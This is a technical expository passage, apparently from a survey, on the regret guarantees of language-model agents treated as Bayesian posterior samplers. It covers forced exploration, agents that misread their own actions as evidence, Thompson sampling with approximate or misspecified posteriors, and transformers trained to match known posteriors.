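Even with sampling, regret can be linear with only two worlds. Suppose a robot has to carry a box past a pillar in two steps. In both worlds, "left, left" and "right, right" succeed and earn 1, and every other pair of subgoals earns 0. The expert for world 1 always recommends "left", and the expert for world 2 always recommends "right". A third subgoal, "read the label", would reveal the world but take one of the two steps. Neither expert recommends it, because both already know which world they are in.

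The prior gives each world probability 1/2, and moving left or right has the same results in both worlds, so the correct posterior stays at 1/2 forever. The Planner draws a new expert for each step and mixes left with right in half of its episodes. Its regret after T episodes is T/2, or 5,000 after 10,000 episodes. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) calls such a trap a "steady state", in which an agent's beliefs can explain all the feedback that its best action produces.

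The example relies on the odd fact that the expert for world 2 still says "right" after a move to the left. He et al. allow this because they require an expert's policy to be optimal only from the start of an episode. Keeping the same expert for a whole episode would solve the problem here.

Redrawing at every step can also be very slow when the worlds do reward actions differently. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) describes two worlds, one that gives a reward only after k consecutive A actions and another that gives one only after k consecutive B actions. The posterior stays evenly split between them until a reward arrives, so the agent chooses A or B with equal probability at every step. It needs about 2^k steps, or about a million for k = 20, while an agent that planned ahead would know which world it was in after 20 steps.

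### Exploring on purpose

He and colleagues' remedy is ε-greedy exploration. At the start of each episode, the Planner decides with probability ε to use a separate exploration policy throughout, and otherwise follows the language model. (Their printed pseudocode swaps the two cases, but the text and the proof have them this way round.)

The exploration policy must produce records that distinguish any two worlds. He et al. measure this by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of records it would produce in each. For distributions p and q, this is 1 − Σ √(pq), which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The squared distance must be at least some η > 0 for every pair of worlds. In the box example, an explorer that picks among the three subgoals at random reads the label in 5/9 of its episodes, so η is 5/9. An explorer that chose at random between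 only left and right would have η = 0.

The theorem also requires that no world be more than c times as probable as another under the prior. With |Z| for the number of worlds, the regret in every world is then at most

Õ( H^(3/2) × √( (T/η) × log(c |Z| √T) ) )

where Õ hides constants and further logarithms. Unlike a Bayesian bound, this one holds for each world separately, and an improbable world costs little extra because the prior enters only through a logarithm.

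The proof balances the reward lost by exploring against the reward lost by following wrong experts. The loss from exploring is at most HεT. After n exploration episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ, the wrong worlds have a total posterior probability of at most 2 log(c|Z|/δ)/(ηn). Since n grows like ε times the number of episodes, the loss from following wrong experts is proportional to 1/(ηε), apart from logarithmic factors. He and colleagues set ε to √(H log(c|Z|√T)/(ηT)), which makes both losses grow roughly like √T.

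For 10,000 episodes of the box example, ε is 4.4%. The expected regret falls from 5,000 to about 360, and most of the remaining regret comes from exploration after the robot has read the label.

The theorem does not cover the example that motivated it, at least when regret is linear. With N = T, some rival worlds are so similar that η is at most about 1/(8T²), so √(T/η) grows like T^1.5, faster than the worst possible regret. Exploration would still work, since with 1,000 worlds, ten successes of the risky subgoal raise the posterior for the true world to about 92%. But the theorem requires the explorer to distinguish every pair of worlds, including pairs whose differences don't affect what it should do.

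### Where pretraining error enters

For an imperfectly trained system, He and colleagues add a term of H²T × Δ to the bound. Δ combines two errors. The first is the average total variation distance between the trained and the ideal language model, multiplied by a coverage ratio. The second is the Reporter's translation error, which counts for more if some physical states are rare in its training data. Δ does not change after training, so the term grows linearly with T, like the penalty for approximate alignment in RAFA. With H = 10, no policy can lose more than 10T, so, ignoring constant factors, the bound is vacuous once Δ reaches 0.1.

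The Reporter's errors also raise the required exploration rate by an amount that does not shrink as T grows. And the result for trained models needs every possible next piece of text to have at least some minimum probability in every world. That excludes worlds with strict rules, such as the one where the risky subgoal always succeeds. (Forced exploration has another use, as a protection for Thompson sampling when the posterior is slightly wrong.)

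### An agent's own actions misread as evidence

So far the Planner has learned only from the results of its subgoals, not from its choice of them. A model trained on ordinary text may also treat its own choices as evidence, as in the earlier example of the two slot machines. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how badly this can mislead the model.

In the simplest case, one of two boxes contains a prize, and the expert in the training records always opens the right one. If a model trained on these records picks a box at random, it then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, although the chance is 1/2.

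*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) relates this to a familiar problem in self-driving cars. Human drivers brake because of a hazard, and braking switches on the brake indicator. A system that imitates them may learn to brake whenever the indicator is already on.

The error can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines, of which the best pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in their model picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an agent with an even prior tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as an expert's, the posterior probability that machine 3 is best becomes

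(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.15/0.45 = 1/3

The agent lost on machine 3, yet its confidence that this machine is the best rose from 0.2 to 0.33. Choosing the machine multiplies its odds of being the best, relative to each other machine, by six, while losing divides them by only three. After five losses in a row on machine 3, the agent would be 89% sure that this machine is the best.

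The repair is to treat the action as an intervention, written do(a) in the mathematics of causality. An intervention sets the action from outside and cuts its link to the hidden fact θ (here, which machine is best). With o for the outcome, the two updates are

- action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Without the factor for the choice, the posterior after one loss is 0.25/(0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 1/13, or about 0.08. After five losses it is 0.001.

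In Ortega and colleagues' simulation, agents that treated their actions as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. One of them chose machine 3 in 19 rounds and won five times. In all three runs where the agent treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the results. The problem would be mild if the best machine paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, because a loss would then divide the odds by 19, more than cancelling the factor of six.

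This mistake would help in the box-carrying example. A robot that said "left" and took this as proof of world 1 would say "left" again and succeed in every episode.

### Training a model to ignore its own choices

A deluded model may have a perfect posterior for the data it was trained on, since experts did produce those records. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) stress in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that a larger model or more data of the same kind therefore won't help. In one of their examples, a language model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a paper, reads its own guess in the context, and then treats it as established.

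Douglas and colleagues also tested a fix on a small transformer trained on examples of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time, and only the experts knew the settings of the other five. The model learned that the lock opens once the last switches are set, so it expected its own guesses to open the lock too. The researchers measured this delusion as a KL divergence between the true and predicted chances of success. Further training on the model's own attempts, with failures labelled as failures, cut the divergence from 1.386 to 0.177. The rate of correct solutions rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because knowing that a guess may be wrong does not reveal the correct settings. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also trains models on their own outputs, may reduce the delusion in language models.

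Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching". The learner picks an action, which goes into the record, but it is scored on the probability it gave to the action an informed expert would have taken. The training data of He and colleagues have the same structure, with uninformed choices in the record and expert choices as labels. Ortega and colleagues say that recordings of experts are not enough, because the rest of a recording no longer applies once the learner departs from it, and another recording that begins with the learner's action may come from a different hidden situation. They left this as an open problem. Researchers still work on related methods. For example, *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) removes the links from hidden intentions to past actions in a causal graph.

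### Which failure each theorem assumes away

He et al. rule out misread actions by assuming that the behaviour policy does not depend on z, so the probabilities of its choices cancel out of the posterior. They suggest platforms such as Wikipedia as a source of text with expert knowledge. The cancellation is doubtful for such text because informed people wrote it, including the parts that would serve as context. They prove that insufficient exploration can happen, rather than assuming it away, and then force the agent to explore, provided that an exploration policy with a reasonable η exists.

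Ortega and Braun's agent treats its actions as interventions by design, so their convergence theorem needs no assumption about who wrote the record. The theorem rules out insufficient exploration with a condition called consistency, which requires that if two worlds look the same while the agent follows the right expert, their experts end up acting alike. The box example violates this condition. RAFA's theorem rules out both failures by assumption, since posterior alignment counts only outcomes as evidence and, in the basic version, concentrability rules out insufficient exploration.

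## Thompson sampling with a slightly wrong posterior

The regret bounds for RAFA and the Planner contain linear error terms, but these are upper bounds, so actual regret may grow more slowly. Showing that a slightly wrong posterior can cause linear regret requires an example. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) constructs such examples for bandits.

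### Measuring the error

In a bandit problem, a Thompson sampler draws an average payout for each slot machine, or arm, from its posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw. It therefore explores in proportion to its uncertainty and stops as that uncertainty fades.

Phan and colleagues let the agent draw from an approximation Q instead of the exact posterior Π. They measure the error by the α-divergence, where π and q are the two probability densities:

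D_α(Π, Q) = (1 − ∫ π^α q^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α))

This becomes the KL divergence from Π to Q as α approaches 1, and from Q to Π as α approaches 0. At α = 1/2, it is four times the squared Hellinger distance.

The choice of α determines which mistakes count most. The divergence is infinite for α of 1 or more if Q gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under the posterior, and for α of 0 or less if Q gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under the posterior. For α between 0 and 1, it is always finite. The question is whether regret stays sublinear if the divergence stays below some constant ε in every round.

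### Two arms and a misleading prior

In an introductory example, the mean reward is 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2. Rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent starts with a misleading prior, which has a mean of 0.1 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each.

Phan and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 rounds each. One agent drew from the exact posterior, another multiplied the posterior's standard deviations by 4.5, and a third multiplied them by 0.3. The KL divergence was about 2 from the posterior to the stretched version and 1.5 from the shrunken version to the posterior. Both approximations led to more regret than the exact posterior.

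The agent with the shrunken posterior is overconfident. In the first round, it has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of playing arm 1, compared with 13% for an exact Thompson sampler. Both agents soon learn that arm 2 yields 0.5, not 0.9. This raises the exact agent's chance of playing arm 1 to about 21% per round, but the overconfident agent's to only about 0.4%. At that rate, the overconfident agent never tries arm 1, the better arm, in roughly two thirds of 100-round runs.

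The agent with the stretched posterior tries both arms and learns which is better, but still often picks the worse one. After 50 typical results from each arm, it picks the worse arm 29% of the time, compared with less than 1% for an agent with the exact posterior.

This example shows higher regret over 100 rounds, which is a weaker result than linear regret. Linear regret requires an error that doesn't shrink with more data. Stretching the posterior by a fixed factor only delays learning, because after about 20 times as many plays (4.5 squared), the agent is as confident as one with the exact posterior.

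### Learning the truth and still choosing badly

By Theorem 1 of Phan and colleagues, such an error exists for every α above 0. Suppose that arm 1 is better and that the prior gives arm 2 some chance of being better. Then for any ε, however small, there is an approximation that stays within ε of the exact posterior in every round, yet sampling from it still picks arm 2 with at least a constant probability.

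The construction divides the posterior density by a number r slightly above 1 wherever arm 1 is best, and moves the freed probability to the region where arm 2 is best. The agent then plays arm 1 with probability at most 1/r. At α = 1 the divergence is at most log r, so an ε of 0.01 allows a 1% chance of playing the worse arm, even after a million rounds.

If the arms have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, this adds about 0.001 to regret per round. Regret grows slowly but linearly, and more exploration cannot fix this because the agent already has the evidence it needs. Regret stays linear even if the agent uses this approximation in only a tenth of the rounds and the best possible policy in the rest.

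### Never collecting the evidence

Theorem 2 covers every α below 1. Here the approximation deletes the part of the posterior in which arm 1 is better and rescales the rest, so the agent always plays arm 2. The theorem needs a prior under which arm 2's average payout is independent of the difference between the two arms.

For example, suppose the agent knows that arm 1 pays either 0.1 more or 0.1 less than arm 2, with a 1% chance of "more". Playing arm 2 reveals what arm 2 pays but nothing about the difference. The posterior probability that arm 2 is better therefore stays at z = 0.99 forever. At α = 0, the divergence is log(1/z), or about 0.01, in every round. If arm 1 is in fact better, the agent loses 0.1 per round, about 100 times as much as in the previous construction, for an error of the same nominal size. (Bayesian regret is only 0.001 per round, because arm 1 is better in just 1%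 of the environments drawn from the prior, but it is also linear.)

More data does not correct this agent, because it never plays arm 1 and every reward it receives is compatible with its belief that arm 2 is better. With a fixed KL divergence from Q to Π, Q can differ less from Π as Π concentrates on the truth. But Π can concentrate on the true difference between the arms only if the agent plays arm 1. An exact Thompson sampler would try arm 1 in 1% of rounds and eventually discover the truth.

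The size of the required error depends on the prior. With even odds on the two arms, this construction needs a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69. Phan and colleagues suggest that regret might be sublinear for errors below the threshold, but they do not prove it.

Limiting the KL divergence in the other direction would prevent the agent from abandoning arm 1 completely. If the divergence from Π to Q were at most 0.01, the rate at which the agent tries arm 1 could fall from once in 100 rounds to about once in 630, but no lower.

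### What forced exploration can repair

The remedy in Theorem 3 is to play a uniformly random arm with probability p_t in round t and to draw from Q otherwise. p_t must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite, as with 1/t. Phan and colleagues prove that regret is then sublinear for α ≤ 0, even if ε is a large constant.

The forced plays supply unlimited evidence about every arm. Under mild conditions on the prior and the rewards, the exact posterior probability of the best arm then approaches 1. The approximation has to follow, which is easiest to see by supposing that it does not. Let the agent keep playing the worse of two arms in 5% of rounds while the evidence against that arm accumulates:

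| Exact posterior probability that the worse arm is best | KL from posterior to approximation (α = 1) | KL from approximation to posterior (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.046 | 0.148 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.051 | 0.492 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.051 | 2.104 |

At α = 0 the divergence grows without limit, so the agent must eventually play the worse arm less under any fixed ε. At α = 1 it levels off at log(1/0.95), so with ε = 0.06 the agent can keep playing the worse arm 5% of the time forever, which is why forced exploration fails for α above 0.

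Training a language model to predict text minimizes the average KL divergence from the correct distribution to the model's, which is the α = 1 case. A low training loss therefore doesn't rule out the persistent errors that forced exploration cannot repair. The bound of He and colleagues is consistent with this, since its pretraining error term remains linear even with forced exploration.

Theorem 3 also gives no rate. With two arms and p_t = 1/t, it takes about 270 million rounds for the expected number of forced plays of each arm to reach ten. With p_t = 1/√t, which also meets the theorem's conditions, it takes about 115 rounds, but the agent wastes more plays later.

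In simulations, forced exploration reduced the regret of the overconfident agent but didn't help the stretched one. It also helped two standard approximations in a problem with 50 arms and 3,000 rounds. One was mean-field variational inference, which ignores correlations between arms, and the other was ensemble sampling, which keeps a few models and draws one of them.

Phan and colleagues then had each approximation choose arms using data collected by an exact Thompson sampler. The overconfident approximation made much better choices, but the stretched approximation did about as badly as before. The same test would be useful for a language model. If its choices improve when it uses data collected by a better explorer, forced exploration may help.

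Applying Theorem 3 itself would require comparing the model's probability of choosing each action with the exact posterior probability that the action is best. This comparison matters most for actions that the record has almost ruled out. If the model still picks such an action 1% of the time however long the record grows, no finite ε works for α ≤ 0. Even for a single record, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws in which the model never picks the action.

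### Stronger conditions on the error

Thompson sampling with an approximate posterior can keep its usual regret growth rate, with larger constants, if two α-divergences between the approximate and exact posteriors both stay bounded. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024) prove this in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* for problems where the expected reward is a linear function of an action's features. They also show that bounding only one divergence is not enough. For ordinary bandits, *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) proves a regret bound of √T times a power of log T for a method that ranks arms by a high quantile of the posterior instead of a random draw.

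The two constructions above suggest why a pair of limits works. The divergence is infinite for α of 1 or more if the agent abandons an arm that might be the best, and it grows without bound for α of 0 or less if the agent keeps playing an arm that the evidence has ruled out. For a language model, researchers would have to verify both limits on every record the agent might produce.

An error that shrinks fast enough also leaves the growth rate of regret unchanged. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) covers tasks with many states, and in its analysis an approximate posterior with a KL error of ε in an episode adds regret proportional to √ε in that episode. If ε falls in inverse proportion to the episode number, the total added regret grows like √T. This matches the weaker requirement for RAFA, that forecast errors shrink like 1/√t, because Pinsker's inequality turns a KL error of 1/t into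 a total variation distance of at most about 1/√t. To use this result, researchers would have to measure a model's error at many record lengths and show that it keeps falling at this rate.

### When only the prior is wrong

An agent may also update perfectly but start from the wrong prior. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare two Thompson samplers on environments drawn from a true prior P. One starts from P and the other from a different prior P′. Over H rounds, their expected total rewards differ by at most

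2 × H² × TV(P, P′) × B

where TV is the total variation distance and B is the largest possible gap between the average payouts of two arms.

The proof compares the two agents' behavior round by round. Given the same record, their action probabilities differ by at most the distance between their posteriors. Averaged over the records that the correctly informed agent produces, that distance is at most twice the distance between the priors, however long the record. Over H rounds, the total variation distance between the two agents' whole histories is therefore at most 2H × TV(P, P′), and a different history can lower the total reward by at most B × H.

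With B = 1 and priors 0.001 apart, the bound is 0.2 for 10 rounds and 20 for 100 rounds. It is vacuous from 500 rounds on, because it is then at least as large as the most the agent could lose. The even prior and the nine-to-one prior in the mint example are 0.4 apart, which makes the bound vacuous from the second round.

The H² factor cannot be removed in general. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which using the wrong one loses about H² × TV/2 in expected reward, when the number of arms is much larger than H and TV is much smaller than 1/H. This is the same expected loss as if the agent had a probability TV, in every round, of losing all its remaining reward.

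A wrong prior mostly hurts in short runs. Simchowitz and colleagues note that over a very long run, the prior only needs to give the true environment a tiny positive weight, because the evidence eventually outweighs the mistake. More evidence does not correct a constant error in drawing from the posterior.

Planning can make an agent more sensitive to its prior. If the agent makes each decision from n posterior draws, the bound grows by a factor of n. For one method that looks two steps ahead, with two actions and ten draws at each stage, the factor is 460.

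To apply the bound to a language model, researchers would need to know both the model's implicit prior over tasks and the actual distribution of tasks. For a Thompson sampler that runs for 100 steps, the two would have to be less than 0.005 apart for the bound to be informative. They would also have to show that the model updates correctly from its own prior, which the theorem assumes.

### Recent bounds that allow for error

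Language models enter the theory directly in work by Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. The task is to find the best text among a vast number of candidates, such as the amino-acid sequence of a heat-stable protein. A separate statistical model, a Gaussian process, computes the posterior over rewards. As results come in, the researchers fine-tune a language model so that it writes each candidate with roughly the probability that this candidate is the best. Their theorem bounds expected regret by

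√(C h T γ) + E[ sum over t = 1, …, T of D_t ]

C depends on the noise, h is the average entropy of the language model's output, and γ is the most information that T observations can give about the rewards. D_t is the language model's error in round t. It is the gap between the model and the ideal distribution on the objective

V = average over candidates x of [ μ_x + σ_x √(2 log(1/p_x)) ]

where μ_x and σ_x are the posterior mean and standard deviation of the reward for x, and p_x is the probability that the language model writes x.

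Suppose two candidates have equal means and standard deviations of 1. The ideal distribution is 50–50, with a V of 1.18. A model that generates one of them 90% of the time has a V of 0.63, so the bound grows by 0.55 each round until fine-tuning corrects the imbalance.

Applying the theorem requires measuring D_t in every round. This is possible for a short list of candidates, but Menet and colleagues think calculating the ideal distribution over all possible texts would take too much computation. The rewards would also have to follow the Gaussian prior, so the theorem still assumes a correct posterior, although that posterior no longer has to come from the language model.

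The method outperformed every alternative tested in experiments on proteins, customer-service answers and quantum circuits, which used language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One alternative, FIBO, which performs Thompson sampling entirely through the prompt, did significantly worse. The experiments measured the best reward found, which doesn't show how large D_t was.

The guarantee in *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (Oliveira, 2026) does not require an exact posterior. In every round, the agent trains a model from a fresh random initialization, with a penalty for moving far from that initialization, and picks the option that the trained model rates highest. Some initializations are close to the truth by chance, and the penalty keeps noisy data from pulling the model away from it. The agent therefore returns to the best option often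 enough to become certain about it.

Oliveira proves that, with high probability, regret after T rounds in a fixed unknown environment is at most of order √T times a power of log T. The proof requires a finite number of options, exactly one best option, and some setting of the model that represents the truth exactly. The power of log T rises with an "effective dimension" d, which describes how rarely an initialization lands near the truth. With d = 100 and constants ignored, the bound drops below T only after more than 10¹²⁸ rounds.

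To apply the theorem to a language model, researchers would have to estimate d and show that training reaches the best setting in every round. The theorem doesn't cover a model that learns only through its prompt, because its weights never change. In a small test with 41 options and 300 rounds, most runs returned to the best option repeatedly, but some rarely or never found it.

Some errors in the posterior are even useful. In *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026) study agents that deliberately raise every likelihood to a power a below 1. (This power is called α in the paper, but it is unrelated to the α-divergence.) The half-weight reasoner from the coin example does this with a = 1/2.

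For rewards that depend on d features through a linear or similar formula, they prove that a power of a = 1/d gives regret of order d^1.5 √T log T. This power widens the posterior, so the agent keeps trying options that might turn out better than expected. With a fixed power such as 1/2, their bound still grows roughly like √T, but its constant grows exponentially with d. They also show that regret can reach order d^1.5 √T when a is about 1/d, whereas the best methods achieve d√T, which is ten times less for 100 features, ignoring constants.

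Underweighting all evidence by the same factor is therefore a fairly mild error. To apply the theorem to a language model, researchers would have to measure how far each observation moves the model's log odds, as a fraction of what Bayes' rule requires. That fraction would have to be below 1 and the same for weak and strong evidence, early and late in the record. If it were inversely proportional to the length of the record, the total weight of the evidence would stop growing, the posterior would stop narrowing and regret would grow linearly.

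## Models trained on tasks whose correct posterior is known

Researchers can rarely check the conditions above on an ordinary language model, because nobody knows its correct posterior. But they can choose a prior, generate tasks from it, train a network on those tasks, and compare its forecasts with those from Bayes' rule.

### Why log loss favours the posterior predictive

Text prediction is usually trained with log loss, which is −log q if the network gave probability q to what came next. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, derive the best possible forecasts when the data come from a known prior. Let D be the examples in the context, x a new question and y its answer. The average loss splits into two parts:

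average loss = E[ −log p(y | x, D) ] + E[ KL divergence from p(· | x, D) to q(· | x, D) ]

Here p is the correct posterior predictive and q is the network's forecast. The first part doesn't depend on the network. The second part is never negative and is zero only if q equals p in every context that can occur, so p has the lowest possible loss. A network reaches that loss if some setting of its weights represents p and training finds that setting.

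In the coin example, the correct forecast of the third flip has an average loss of 0.593 nats, and the half-weight reasoner's forecast has 0.605. The difference is the KL divergence after two equal flips, 0.0174 nats, multiplied by the 68% of sequences that start that way. Errors in rare contexts barely affect the average loss. An error of one nat in a context that occurs once in a million sequences raises it by only 0.000001 nats. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the model to correct such an error, but posterior alignment requires a correct forecast there too.

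### Small networks that nearly match the posterior

Müller and colleagues call a network trained this way a prior-data fitted network. At each training step, a program draws a task from the prior, generates a dataset from that task, hides some of the answers and trains the network to predict them. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network makes predictions for a new dataset in a single pass. Müller and colleagues also removed the signals that normally mark each item's position in a transformer's input, so the order of the examples cannot affect the forecast, as it can in ordinary language models.

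They tested the networks on Gaussian processes, priors over curves for which the posterior predictive can be computed exactly. When the network was given two points on a curve, its predicted means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The match held for datasets of up to 2,000 examples and improved with more training. When the smoothness of the curves was also unknown, no exact formula existed, but the network came closer to the correct forecast than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similarly close match for priors containing two, five or ten candidate distributions.

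These networks output forecasts, while RAFA's sampling variant needs draws of whole hypotheses. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers to produce such draws for several common statistical models. The draws were similar in quality to those from the best conventional methods.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built tests, which they call wind tunnels, that a network cannot pass by memorizing. One uses a secret code that maps 20 symbols one-to-one onto 20 others. After 17 pairs, the correct forecast for a new symbol gives each of the three unused outputs a probability of 1/3. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes, so a test code almost certainly did not appear in training. Another test uses hidden Markov models with five hidden states, and each sequence begins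 with a description of the model that generated it.

Transformers with about 2.7 million parameters made forecasts whose entropy was off by only 0.003 bits on average for the codes and 0.000075 bits for the Markov models. Two different forecasts can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. The KL divergence was 0.00082 nats for new symbols in the codes and 0.00011 nats for the Markov models, and the total variation distances were 0.027 and 0.018. These figures are inconsistent, because Pinsker's inequality limits the average distances to 0.020 and 0.0074 for those divergences.

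Even the smaller distances are large for a regret bound. With the constants used earlier, RAFA's extra regret term is 40dT, or about 0.8T and 0.3T here. A bound with an extra 0.8T guarantees almost nothing. A match that looks perfect on a graph can therefore be too rough for the theorem to give a useful bound.

The error also grows with the length of the record. The Markov-model network was trained on sequences of 20 steps, and its entropy error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 at 50. These errors are still small, but RAFA's bound keeps its √T growth only if errors shrink with experience. A variant without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps, but its error rose to 0.56 at 30 and 1.79 at 50. The maximum possible entropy is 2.32 bits. Testing this network only at the training length would not have shown how badly it fails on longer records.

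Architecture and training details also affect accuracy. In a separate comparison, an LSTM was nearly as accurate as a transformer on the codes, but its error on the Markov models was 0.41 bits, compared with 0.049 for the transformer and 0.024 for Mamba, a newer recurrent design. That transformer's error was about 650 times the 0.000075 bits reached by a transformer of almost the same size.

Training sometimes fails to find the correct posterior. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) gave a network pairs of numbers from 0 to 15. The hidden rule was equally likely to be a constant shift, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps round after 15, or an arbitrary one-to-one code. Suppose the pairs are 2→5 and 9→12. A constant shift of 3 explains both, but an arbitrary code that sends 2 to 5 has only a 1/15 chance of sending 9 to 12. The posterior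 probability of a constant shift is therefore 15/16, and a third matching pair raises it to 0.995.

A network trained on the plain numbers came fairly close to the correct posterior, with an entropy error of 0.12 bits. Dalal and colleagues then replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, and supplied a key. Relabelling does not change the correct posterior, but the error was 1.28 bits, and making the network 112 times larger did not help. The network could invert such a key and do the arithmetic on plain numbers, but did not learn to combine the two. It handled changing symbols well when the rule needed no arithmetic, for example when applying the code twice always returned the original symbol.

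### Training on the best action

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the same loss to train an agent. The network, called a decision-pretrained transformer, receives a record of actions and rewards from an unknown task, along with the current state, and learns to predict the best action in that state. Because expected log loss is lowest when the predicted conditional probabilities are correct, the ideal network follows each task's optimal policy in proportion to the task's posterior probability, as He and colleagues' Planner does with its experts. In a bandit, sampling actions from the ideal network's output is Thompson sampling, although the network was not trained to explore.

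Lee and colleagues prove, under two assumptions, that the agent's behaviour has exactly the same distribution as posterior sampling that starts from the training prior. The first assumption is that the network's output equals the correct conditional probability for every possible record, which is posterior alignment for actions. The second is "compliance", which means that the actions in the training records depend only on what the record shows. Records made by informed experts violate compliance, and in the experiments a network trained partly on such records behaved differently.

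For tasks with several steps, the theorem uses a modified network that also reads its own actions from the current episode and treats them as if an expert had chosen them. This deliberate error makes the network follow one sampled task until the episode ends, as the robot in the box-carrying example needed to do. After the episode, its actions join the main record, where they no longer count as evidence. The experiments on multi-step tasks used a simpler network without this feature.

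The resulting regret over K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, is at most

Õ( C H^(3/2) S √(AK) )

where C is the largest ratio between a task's probability in use and its probability in training. If some task is 100 times more common in use, the bound is 100 times larger. If the agent meets a task that training left out, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

In tests with five slot machines and 500 rounds, the network's regret matched that of Thompson sampling and UCB, an algorithm that favours uncertain options. The network also did well when the rewards were noisier than in training. In another experiment, the rewards depended on a few hidden features of the machines. The training records came from a Thompson sampler that did not use this structure, yet the network learned to use it and did almost as well as an algorithm that was given the features in advance.

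Matching regret over 500 rounds does not establish the equality that the theorem assumes. Phan and colleagues construct a case in which an agent whose output is within 0.01 nats of the correct one can still pick the worse machine 1% of the time forever. Over 500 rounds, that is about five bad choices, which would be hard to notice.

### A useful departure from the training prior

Researchers could generate as many tasks as they needed for these experiments, but a real training set has a limited number. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested how the number of tasks affects what a network learns. A task is a list w of eight hidden numbers. Each example has eight random inputs x and a target y, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by w, plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The prompt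 holds up to 16 examples, and the network predicts each target from the examples before it.

The researchers drew M tasks from a Gaussian distribution and used only those M in training. A reasoner whose prior contains exactly these tasks would estimate w by

w_est = Σ_i c_i w_i, with c_i proportional to exp( −Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / (2σ²) )

This is a weighted average of the memorized tasks, and it has the lowest possible training loss. A reasoner whose prior is the whole Gaussian distribution would use ridge regression instead:

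w_est = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs seen so far. Ridge regression is optimal for new tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network followed the memorized prior, performing nearly optimally on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew further, its predictions approached those of ridge regression much faster than the memorized-prior formula's did.

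To test whether the network had not finished learning, Raventós and colleagues gave it more training sequences for the same tasks. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra training generally moved its forecasts towards the memorized-prior answer. With 2¹⁵ or more, it moved them towards ridge regression, even on the training tasks, where ridge regression has the higher loss. Each task had already appeared in about 3,900 sequences by the end of the standard run. For a smaller network, the threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks and stayed there when training was four times as long. A far longer run might still end at the memorized prior, but the learning curves showed no sign of this.

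This departure from Bayes' rule is useful because the memorized prior gives every new task zero probability, which no evidence can raise. When a task has eight hidden numbers, a new task is typically about 0.9 from the nearest of 32,768 memorized ones, by a rough calculation. After 16 examples, ridge regression is off by only about 0.5.

Above the threshold, the network's forecasts closely match those of a Bayesian whose prior is the Gaussian distribution that produced the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian, which is accurate only relative to a prior over the list of training tasks. When they drew the training tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the network approached the best predictor for that distribution. Blurring the memorized tasks does not fully explain this, because the network beat a predictor that replaced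 every memorized task with a small Gaussian cloud of the best possible width.

For an agent, the broader prior is better, since most tasks it meets will be new. But it means we can't determine a network's prior from its training data alone. Penalizing large weights lowered the threshold, and making the small network deeper or wider raised it. Using the broader prior also violates the maximum-likelihood condition in RAFA's corollary, because the memorized prior fits the training data better. Training used squared error, so the experiment compared only average predictions and didn't test whether the network captured the uncertainty around them.

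### Teaching language models to update

Ordinary language models are not trained specifically on tasks with a known posterior. The review *Everything Is Prediction* notes that they only partly pass tests of exchangeability and of the martingale property, which requires the expected future belief to equal the present belief. Fine-tuning on such a task might bring them closer to Bayes' rule.

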